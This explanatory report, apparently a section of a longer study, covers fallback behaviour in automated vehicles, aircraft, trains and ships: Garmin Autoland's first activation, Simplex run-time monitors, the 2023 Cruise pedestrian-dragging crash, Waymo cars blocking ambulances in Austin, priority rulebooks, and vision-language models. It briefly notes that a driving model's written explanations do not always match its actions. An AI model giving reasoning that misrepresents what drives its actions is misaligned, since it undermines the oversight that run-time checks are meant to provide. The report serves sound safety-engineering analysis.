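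Garmin Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, the day of the San Francisco blackout. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a King Air with two pilots on board was climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland started automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and broadcast that it would land in 19 minutes because of "pilot incapacitation".

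Both pilots were conscious but left the system on because they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained fault. They were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Another pilot heard one of them report the pressure loss through an oxygen mask, but the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio. The controller cleared it to land on any runway and told other pilots to wait. The aircraft landed safely.

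The fallback worked, but it wrongly announced that a pilot was incapacitated. It had detected low cabin pressure, which can incapacitate a pilot but had not done so here. A message such as "cabin pressure lost, automatic landing in progress" would have been accurate whether or not the pilots were conscious. The operator also described the emergency functions as all-or-nothing, which limited the pilots' communication while the system was on. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* notes that a pilot can switch Autoland off, but these pilots would then have had to fly the aircraft themselves.

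Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that over 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, and that this was still its only recorded real-world activation. One success shows that the system can work but is little evidence of how often it will. Even a system that fails 19 times out of 20 could succeed on its first use. Confidence in Autoland therefore rests mainly on its certification and test flights.

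### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor checks a controller during operation and overrides it before it can cause harm. The main controller can be a human pilot, a neural network or any other system that engineers can't fully verify in advance. Hobbs and colleagues stress that even with a monitor, the main controller must still merit some confidence.

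The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. It has a complex controller that performs the task, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. The monitors and fallback controllers for cars described earlier use the same basic idea.

#### When to switch

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to decide which controller runs. The module calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the backup then took over. If the vehicle would stay safe, the complex controller can continue. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

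Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s, the backup can brake at 4 m/s², and the module checks ten times a second. The car can still stop if the wall is at least *v*²/(2*a*), or 50 metres, away. If the complex controller then commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would travel 2.01 metres in the next tenth of a second and reach 20.2 m/s. It would then need about 51.01 metres to stop.

If the wall is 54 metres away, the car would have 51.99 metres left after that step, so the module allows the acceleration. If the wall is 53 metres away, the car would have only 50.99 metres left, which is too little to stop in. The module therefore rejects the command and brakes at once, while the car has 53 metres and needs only 50 to stop.

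The result depends on the assumed braking rate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it hits the wall at about 49 km/h, even though the decision module worked as designed. Engineers therefore add a margin for poor grip, sensor errors and delays, but a larger margin makes the backup intervene more often when it isn't needed.

The design must also specify when the complex controller regains control. If it regains control as soon as the car is safe, it may accelerate again, and the two controllers could alternate several times a second. A *latched* system prevents this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, while other systems stay latched until a human resets them. ISO's minimal risk manoeuvres for cars are also latched, since the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically.

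#### The limits of the method

One formula covers every state from which the car can stop before the wall. A real vehicle has many more variables, so its set of recoverable states is hard to calculate. Engineers can compute a smaller, cautious set in advance, but the backup then sometimes intervenes too early. The vehicle can instead simulate the recovery while operating, as Auto GCAS does. This copes better with changing surroundings, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on switching.

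Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe a system that checks the backup controller's plans during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that when the backup in this type of design can't find a new plan, the vehicle stays safe by following the last plan that passed the check until it reaches a safe state. Mehmood and colleagues proved their architecture safe and applied it to simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft didn't collide.

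The decision module still has to work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers and the module run on one computer, a crash can disable all three.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, applies run-time assurance to functions too complex for conventional verification. It allows several backup functions, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and keeping out of forbidden airspace. When these conflict, NASA's software, which LeClair and colleagues used in their tests, deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. An aircraft might therefore climb away from a hill into forbidden airspace. A single system that handles all the dangers together could find a path that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

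### Trains

Most trains have long had a fallback for an unresponsive driver. On many, the driver has to press a pedal or button at intervals to show that they are alert. If they don't, the train sounds a warning and then brakes.

Modern signalling also checks the train's speed. Under the European Train Control System, a train receives permission to travel as far as a stated point, and its onboard computer calculates the maximum speed at each distance from that point. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer brakes. On lines that send these permissions by radio, the railway can also set how long a train may be out of contact before it must react, for example by braking. The signalling keeps the track ahead clear for the whole stopping distance, which is almost 5 km for a train braking at 0.7 m/s² from 300 km/h.

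Unattended metros, such as Copenhagen's, run with no staff on the train. Barriers or detectors keep people off the track, and staff in a control centre can speak to passengers and send help. Stopping immediately isn't always the best response, even on a protected track. On many of these lines, if a passenger sets off an alarm in a tunnel, the train continues to the next station, where passengers can get out and staff or firefighters can reach them.

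Even on a protected track, a train's own equipment can fail. In June 2019, an unattended train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from a terminus, hit the buffers and injured more than a dozen people. Investigators found that a broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The train control system had registered the change, but nothing checked whether the motors had too.

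### Ships

A ship in open water often has hours to deal with a failure. If it loses power 10 nautical miles from the coast and drifts towards land at 2 knots, it has five hours before it runs aground. The crew may be able to repair the engine, drop an anchor or call a tug.

In a harbour, the same ship may be unable to reach a safe state. In March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power about a kilometre from a bridge in Baltimore and hit it roughly four minutes later. The *Dali* had a full crew and local pilots on board, but they couldn't steer it clear. The pilots' warning gave police time to stop traffic onto the bridge, but six members of a road crew already on it died.

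The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. It planned a voluntary code for May 2026, followed by a period of practical experience. A mandatory code is due by 2030 and would take effect in 2032, so the fallback requirements are not yet binding in late 2026.

Drafts of the code use concepts similar to those for cars. The designers define an *operational envelope*, the conditions and tasks that the ship and its operators can handle, and one or more *fallback states* for when the ship can't stay within it. These might include holding position in deep water, anchoring or heading for a safer area at low speed. An anchorage that is safe in calm weather may be useless in a storm, so the ship needs more than one fallback state. The drafts also keep a human master responsible for every ship,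 even if the master is on shore.

### What carries over to road vehicles

The most useful drone practice to copy is checking the fallback against each route before departure. A robotaxi company could then avoid roads without an acceptable place to stop, as Kröger and Brettin suggest, or require more backup equipment on them. The Nogales crash also shows that the vehicle must check which of its systems still work before it starts the fallback.

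Auto GCAS is harder to transfer to a taxi. Its monitor compares the aircraft's path with a map of hills, which don't move. A train's signalling system tracks where other trains are. The taxi's monitor has to use sensors to detect cars and pedestrians, and those sensors may include the ones that have just failed.

A fighter jet that pulls up at the last moment usually has no other aircraft close behind it, but a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. A planned fallback on the road should therefore start earlier.

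A driverless car also cannot switch off its fallback when the fallback's assessment is uncertain. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can switch off because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft and can continue. If a driverless car's fallback did nothing, the faulty automated driving system would keep driving.

The taxi also has much less time. The King Air announced its landing 19 minutes ahead, so the controller could close the airport to other traffic. The taxi could reach a stationary car on its motorway in 5.4 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to clear the road. If its lane normally carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 500 would approach during a 20-minute stop. Each driver would have to notice the taxi and slow down or change lanes without advance warning.

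## Where rules written in advance fail

A fallback rule that seems sound when written can still fail in use, and writing more rules helps with only some of these failures. The vehicle may not recognise the trigger, or may recognise it but misjudge what has happened. Two rules may require opposite actions. The response may protect the passengers but harm someone outside the vehicle. The engineers may also never have thought of the case.

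### Missed triggers

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active roadworks. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that a widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic.

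The published accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the roadworks or detected them and chose the wrong path. Either way, a car that drives on into a work zone hasn't started a fallback, so its ability to pull over doesn't help. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists a similar case from a California legislative hearing, where a witness described robotaxis driving through emergency scenes and into fallen power lines.

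A company can easily overlook cases where a fallback rule should have triggered but didn't, because the car's log shows normal driving. It has to find them from other evidence, such as police reports, complaints, or a comparison of the car's route with roadwork records.

Even after a software update, a car may fail to recognise when a rule applies. In November 2025, Austin's school district wrote that Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year. Waymo updated its software, but the Austin Chronicle reports that the violations continued. The legal rule is simple, so the cars probably have trouble recognising when it applies.

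### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco until one of them dragged a pedestrian along the street. Cruise (2024) later released two outside investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company had dealt with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

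At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path, so it didn't check whether the Nissan might hit her.

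The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of the car |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h |
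| 0.23 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 after | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 after | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, with the pedestrian underneath |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only if it had started to brake as soon as she landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers take more than a second to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman puts more weight on what happened before that moment, because the car had detected a pedestrian getting stuck in traffic and could have slowed down.

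#### The wrong diagnosis

The fallback triggered as intended when the car detected that it had hit something. The car then had to either make an emergency stop and stay there or pull over to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on whether the impact was at the front or the side.

The software located the impact from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact, and chose the milder response of pulling over.

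The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software didn't treat the location as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It reached 12 km/h (7.7 mph) and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres (20 feet).

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped dragging her because her body interfered with its wheels. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a vehicle fault, and a separate rule for faults stopped the car. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

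Cruise's software followed its rules but applied them to a wrong description of the collision. When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the car was already responding as though it had hit a person when it pulled over. Its failure to identify the pedestrian as a person therefore did not cause it to move. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

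#### Moving before anyone could look

Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting for them would have done little harm, because the car had already stopped on a city street with a 25 mph limit. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

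Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. Koopman would require a car to stay still after a crash until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath it.

The people involved also had trouble with their procedures. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work.

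#### The recall and the changed rule

The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not properly told officials about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that a car with the updated collision detection software would have remained stationary in the same crash.

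The recall report doesn't explain how the new software reaches that result. Cruise might have improved the way the car locates an impact, which would fix this misreading but still let the car move after a different one. Or it might have programmed the car to stay still after any contact with a person. That rule would also cover misreadings nobody has anticipated, but it would leave more cars blocking lanes after minor collisions.

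In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in 5 million miles is

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39 per cent

at the higher rate, and about 5 per cent at the lower one. Cruise could therefore easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

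The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had by then ceased operations and had no automated driving software running on public roads. The changed rule therefore never built up a long record.

### Stops that harm people outside the vehicle

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in central Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call at 1:58 am, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a nearby street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was on its way to pick up a passenger. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker, and after at least a minute the car drove into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the car left less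 than two minutes after the officer arrived.

The ambulance service said the obstruction had no significant effect on patient care. But city officials described a longer delay at a hearing in April. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and four or five more Waymos stopped at a junction on it, with ambulances queuing behind them. Responders spent several minutes trying to wave the cars on, then contacted Waymo's remote assistants, who got the cars moving.

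Austin already had a rule meant to prevent this. The city expects robotaxi companies to keep their cars out of a zone extending about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. The Austin Chronicle quotes an ambulance commander saying that Waymo's exclusion zone was "significantly smaller" than that. Staff also testified that the company didn't set it up quickly. Such a rule works only if someone tells the company about the emergency and the company redirects its cars before they arrive.

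Nobody has publicly explained why the first car stopped, though Waymo gave officials a confidential account. The car may have been performing a fallback, or it may have paused because it couldn't get through. The effect on the ambulance crew was the same either way, but the difference matters to engineers because a better minimal risk manoeuvre would not help a car that never started one.

Moving can harm responders too. In October 2025, a Waymo drove into a fire scene in Austin and reversed over a hose. When firefighters filled the hose with water, the car became stuck on it. A rule requiring cars to get out of the way of emergency crews could make such accidents more likely, unless the cars could also recognise hoses, cables and people working on the ground.

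### What "When Stopping Fails" found

In a survey published in June 2026, Tandon and colleagues used news reports, official filings and hearings to collect incidents in which automated vehicles obstructed traffic or failed to cooperate with people. Their table has 11 entries, five from a single California hearing in 2024. Some entries describe one event, while others summarise repeated ones, such as robotaxis making unplanned stops in front of buses and trams.

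The survey sorts the failures by the part of the driving system involved. *Perception* is recognising the scene, *planning* is choosing what to do, and *control* is carrying it out. Most entries have two labels. Control appears in seven, planning in six and perception in five. The labels are a useful start, but they are the researchers' interpretations, because news reports rarely include the data needed to tell which part of the software failed.

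The table also groups different problems under the heading of stopping, including a car that drove away from police officers and a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. The survey attributes the Cruise pedestrian's worse injuries to a sudden stop, but according to Exponent's analysis, the car dragged her by pulling over after it had stopped.

Reported incidents can't provide a failure rate without the total number of stops, including those that caused no trouble. Eleven harmful stops would be 1.1 per cent of 1,000 stops but 0.0011 per cent of a million. News reports also favour dramatic cases. The City of Austin's list of 248 incidents since 2023 has similar limits, because the city hasn't independently verified the reports and the number of robotaxis has changed.

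Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, which they blame on inconsistent reporting. They hope it is representative, but they can't show that without knowing what is missing. The survey is better evidence that certain failures are possible than of how common they are. For example, one blocked ambulance is enough to show that a fallback rule needs to take ambulances into account.

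The researchers want vehicles to cooperate with people instead of just stopping. They propose software that recognises who has authority at a scene, follows spoken instructions and estimates its own confidence. A vehicle would check that an instruction was lawful, feasible and safe before following it. They also recommend using published data on roadworks and giving remote staff more ways to help. The survey reviews existing research on these ideas but doesn't test them together in a vehicle.

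### When two rules conflict

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Brooks describes reaching the end of a one-way street and finding the road ahead closed for construction. The only legal choice was to stop. Brooks instead drove the wrong way down a one-way street, and points out that empty driverless cars that stopped would back up at the junction.

Engineers can deal with conflicts like this by deciding in advance which rule matters more. Censi and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a formal method that they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules arranged by priority.

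The method ranks outcome *x* at least as high as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. So no number of small benefits under lower-priority rules can offset a serious violation.

Suppose a driverless taxi with a broken forward lidar has stopped in a narrow street, and an ambulance arrives behind it. The taxi's rules, in order of priority, are to avoid hitting people, avoid delaying emergency vehicles, and stay off the pavement. The taxi has three options, with scores invented for this example.

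| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Delay to the ambulance | Distance driven on the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay where it is | 0 | 120 seconds | 0 |
| Pull partly onto the pavement | 0 | 10 seconds | 8 metres |
| Drive on to the next junction | 1 in 1,000 | 5 seconds | 0 |

Driving on would delay the ambulance least, but the taxi can't do this because it violates the most important rule. The other two options are equal on that rule. Pulling onto the pavement delays the ambulance less than staying put, so the taxi chooses it. The 8 metres on the pavement don't change the choice because letting ambulances through ranks above staying off the pavement. If the city reversed that ranking, the taxi would stay where it was. The ranking is written in the rulebook, so a regulator can object to it before an emergency.

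A strict ranking can also give poor results. If the taxi's sensors can't rule out a one-in-a-million chance that someone is on the pavement, pulling over slightly violates the top rule, so the taxi stays put and delays the ambulance by two minutes. That delay could be far more dangerous to the patient than pulling over would be to anyone on the pavement. Engineers could treat very small risks as zero, or count the danger to the patient under the first rule, but either solution requires a judgement that isn't part of the ranking.

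Censi and colleagues also allow two rules to be left unranked relative to each other. If one option is better on the first rule and another is better on the second, the rulebook doesn't determine which to choose. Leaving the rules unranked is honest if society hasn't settled which matters more, but the vehicle still needs some way to choose.

Later studies tested how well rulebooks match people's judgement and whether a car can use them quickly enough. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou and colleagues asked people to compare different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios. A handwritten rulebook based on 14 driving rules predicted their preferences nearly as accurately as models trained on the answers. Majority preference can reveal a ranking that most people would find strange, but it doesn't prove safety.

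Speed is a problem because the number of possible combinations doubles with each rule. If a path can either satisfy or break each of ten rules, there are 1,024 combinations to rank. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer et al., 2023) converts the ranking into a single score that a computer can optimise. The planner produced about seven to ten plans a second in simulated driving. That would be fast enough for the taxi beside the ambulance, but a car about to crash has less time.

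Even a rulebook that put human safety first might not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. The software had wrongly located her beside the car, so it could have calculated that pulling over would not hurt her. The rulebook would also have needed a rule that treated uncertainty about her position as a danger.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Engineers can't write a separate rule for every combination of problems. With 30 single causes of a fallback, slightly more than the 27 that Kröger and Brettin listed, the number of pairs is

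30 × 29 / 2 = 435.

If each pair of causes can occur in ten road settings, such as a tunnel, a roundabout or a motorway bend, there are 4,350 combinations. The 4,060 possible groups of three causes add another 40,600 across the same settings. The order of events can also matter. A car may have time to leave the motorway if its lidar fails before it enters fog, but may not if the lidar fails in the middle of a fog bank.

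Many of these combinations need the same response, so engineers can group them by what the vehicle can still do. Cruise's software used five *degraded states*. In the mildest, the car finished its shift before going for maintenance, and in the next, it finished its trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. More serious faults made it pull over or slow to a stop while avoiding places such as junctions. In the worst state, it stopped quickly in its lane. A new combination of faults doesn't need its own rule if the software can place it in one of these states.

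This grouping works for faults in the vehicle but can leave out what is happening around it. On the night of the crash, Cruise's car had all its driving functions, and nothing in its list of faults would have indicated that a pedestrian was underneath.

#### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, a subject it calls the *safety of the intended functionality*. A camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky has, in the standard's terms, a *functional insufficiency*. Koopman places the Cruise crash in this category.

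The standard divides possible situations according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The vehicle handles it and engineers have evidence that it does | Engineers know that the vehicle may behave dangerously |
| Unknown | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | The vehicle may behave dangerously and nobody has realised |

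Engineers often call the last group "unknown unsafe". Kröger and Brettin's category of events "unconsidered by design" overlaps with it. The aim of the standard is to make both hazardous groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives, but they first have to discover the unknown ones, for example through simulations, road tests and reports from vehicles in service.

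Nobody can directly measure how many unknown hazards remain. A company can track how often its vehicles encounter new ones, but that rate changes when the company enters another city or updates its software. The Star reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations "they have no script to handle" as the company expands to 15 or more US cities.

An event can also remain unknown because engineers dismiss it as too strange. During Cruise's internal discussions, staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was unusual, it is not unusual for a person to end up under a car after a collision. A rule for that situation wouldn't have needed to predict how the pedestrian got there.

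The best argument for general rules is that one rule can cover many situations. "Do not move after hitting a person until you know where they are" covers a pedestrian thrown by another car, a cyclist who falls and a child who runs out from behind a van. But general rules often have drawbacks. This one would leave cars standing in traffic after harmless contacts, and it still depends on the car detecting that it has hit something. Brooks considers giving cars broad principles to reason from, but expects that cars would also need many detailed laws and would have trouble perceiving the situations the principles apply to.

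### Explicit rules or reasoning about new situations

Explicit rules are easier to audit. Exponent could trace the Cruise software's steps from the hidden pedestrian to the side-impact classification to the pull-over. Cruise could change the software and check what it would have done in the same crash. Firefighters and police can also learn what a car with fixed rules is likely to do.

No list of rules covers every situation, and a car without a suitable rule has to use a default response, usually stopping. Someone who has never seen a fire hose across a road can still work out that they shouldn't drive over it. Several research groups are trying to give vehicles a similar ability with *vision-language models*, which learn from large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a scene.

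*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model of this kind that plans a path for the car and briefly explains the causes relevant to its decision. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only the path. It responded in 99 milliseconds in a test vehicle, during which a car at 28 m/s travels less than 3 metres. This weakens the objection that such models are too slow to drive. However, the results concern driving in general and don't show how well the model would handle a broken sensor or a person under the car.

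Damaged sensors could be a particular problem. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions, using normal images, degraded images and no images at all. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the wording of the question instead of what was in the picture, especially when the images were poor or missing. A fallback system that uses such a model might therefore confidently describe an ordinary street when its camera is covered in mud. Models released since early 2025 may do better, but a manufacturer would need to repeat this test before relying on them.

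Tandon and colleagues review research on machine recognition of human gestures, which has had mixed results. A neural network trained specifically on traffic controllers' signals identified almost 97 per cent of them and took about 0.6 seconds. The tests used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather common at emergencies. General vision-language models had trouble interpreting pedestrians' moving gestures.

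Reasoning systems are also harder to check. A manufacturer can test every branch of a small set of rules, but it can't list every scene and question that a language model might face. The model's written explanation helps only if it reflects the real cause of the action. NVIDIA used additional training to make its model's explanations match its actions more often, which shows that they don't always match.

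The two approaches can overlap. Cruise's rules for responding to a collision were explicit, but the car used machine learning to predict how people and vehicles would move. A rule that is easy to read can still depend on perception software that nobody can fully inspect.

### Combining them

One way to combine the approaches is to let a reasoning model choose among fallbacks that conventional software has already checked. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use a fast detector to flag unusual scenes. A slower language model then determines whether the robot needs a fallback and which one. Meanwhile, the planning software keeps the robot where it can still carry out any of the available fallbacks.

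Waiting for the model limits the vehicle's speed. Suppose the driverless taxi can detect obstacles 150 metres away, brakes at 4 m/s², and has a model that takes three seconds to return an output. At speed *v*, in metres per second, the taxi travels 3*v* metres while it waits and needs another *v*²/8 metres to stop. At 28 m/s (about 101 km/h), the total is 182 metres, which exceeds the detection range. The taxi would have to stay below about 89 km/h or begin braking before it had the output.

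The model can also reason about failures before they happen. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai et al., 2025) describes a system in which vision-language models regularly identify possible failures and safe places nearby. If a monitor later triggers a fallback, faster software plans a route to one of those places and avoids areas the models have identified as dangerous. The system classified dangers more accurately than slow reasoning models prompted only when an answer was needed. It also improved safety in simulations and on a small drone. A drone can hover or land in places where a car can't stop, so the results don't transfer directly to a motorway.

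Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can overrule a complex controller, could add another check. The monitor can reject a path that passes too close to a detected vehicle or that the car's tyres can't follow. But it can't check whether the model has interpreted a scene correctly. If the model classifies a fire hose as a painted line, a path over the hose may pass every distance and speed check.

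For that reason, it would be safer at first to let the vision-language model block movements but not authorise them. In the Cruise crash, an explicit rule could have kept the car still after the impact while the model analysed the side camera's images. If the model had detected the pedestrian's legs, it could have blocked the pull-over and alerted the remote assistants. If it had detected nothing, the car would still have had to wait for a person to check. The company would then need enough assistants to answer quickly, because a car that waits too long in its lane may block the ambulance.

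## Making the rules clear to machines, operators and people on the road

Austin and Waymo agreed that robotaxis should stay away from major emergencies, but they used exclusion zones of different sizes. After the March 2026 shooting in Austin, several robotaxis got in the way of ambulances.

### The argument that communication is the bottleneck

People often agree about what a driverless car should do in an emergency. Lawmakers then have to write that agreement into a statute, and a regulator has to turn it into detailed requirements. Engineers work out what the requirements mean for their vehicle and write the software. The company tells its remote assistants and fire crews how the car will behave. At the scene, the car has to recognize a firefighter's raised hand, and the firefighter has to predict what the car will do.

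Some of the meaning can get lost at each step. If each of five steps preserves the meaning 95 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole chain preserves it only

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent

of the time. A manufacturer can improve its sensors by itself, but to improve this chain it needs the help of lawmakers, regulators and hundreds of fire services. Communication could therefore hold back fallback rules even after engineers have solved the technical problems.

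Several writers support parts of this argument, though none claims that communication is a bigger obstacle than perception, staffing, hardware or incentives. Rizaldi and colleagues complain in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017) that traffic rules are rarely as detailed as an engineer would expect. Tandon and colleagues focus more on the road scene, where police officers and road workers can overrule the traffic lights and lane markings that driving software relies on. The motoring journalist Hogan describes driving as partly social in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, because drivers wave each other through junctions and read each other's faces.

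### From statute to regulation

California's rules for emergency zones changed in meaning when regulators first turned the statute into draft regulations. The statute, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, lets emergency officials send robotaxi companies an *emergency geofencing message*, an electronic order to keep cars out of an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the draft in April 2025. Commenters objected that it defined "emergency" differently from the statute and that its requirements for these messages went beyond the statute's. The DMV accepted both objections and changed the definitions to match the statute, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*.

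Officials replaced their definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" with SAE's after companies pointed out that the draft didn't follow industry standards. Engineers and permit officers can now use the same definitions.

Public comment caught these differences before the rules took effect, so the chain is more reliable than the simple multiplication suggests. But checking takes time, and the DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, a year after publishing the first draft. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018.

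Some of the wording is still open to interpretation. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft from February 2026, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the ADS from "reliably" performing the driving task "on a sustained basis", but it doesn't quantify either phrase. If a car's lidar drops out for two seconds once a week, one manufacturer might count each dropout as a failure, while another might not. Under the draft, a company applying to deploy a level 3 feature would have to report a year's worth of these failures, so two identical cars could have very different records.

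### From regulation to code

Engineers can check whether a car follows a rule only if they can express the rule in quantities that the car measures. Suppose a regulator writes, "If the forward lidar fails, the vehicle must stop in a safe place as soon as possible." An engineer might translate this into *temporal logic*, a mathematical notation for statements about the order and timing of events. In plain words, the result would be:

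If the lidar fails at time *t*, then at some moment between *t* and *t* + *T* the vehicle's speed is zero and it is in a safe place.

In a fallback rule, "fails" needs a numerical threshold, such as half a second without valid measurements, and "safe place" needs a list of conditions. The vehicle might have to be at least a metre from moving traffic, outside any junction and off railway tracks, with room for the passenger to get out.

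An engineer turns "as soon as possible" into a time limit, *T*, which can determine the manoeuvre. In the earlier example, the driverless taxi needed 67 seconds to reach a refuge one kilometre away, so it could go there under a limit of 70 seconds but not 60. Read literally, "as soon as possible" could require the taxi to brake in its lane, which takes 7 seconds from 28 m/s. By choosing *T*, the engineer makes a safety decision that the regulator left open.

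The condition also requires the vehicle to be stationary at some moment but not to remain stationary, a flaw that is easy to miss in the English sentence. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian would have met the condition, because it stood still for a twentieth of a second before it pulled over. The engineer has to add that the speed stays at zero until the exit condition is met. The rule also has to cover roads where the vehicle can't reach a safe place in time.

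Under Texas law, a driver who has stopped for a school bus may not continue until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car to go, or the bus's warning signal stops. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus, or began to, and then set off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In that report, Waymo also mentions features designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. A car that tries to get out of a bus's way might move when it should wait, although the report doesn't establish that this happened.

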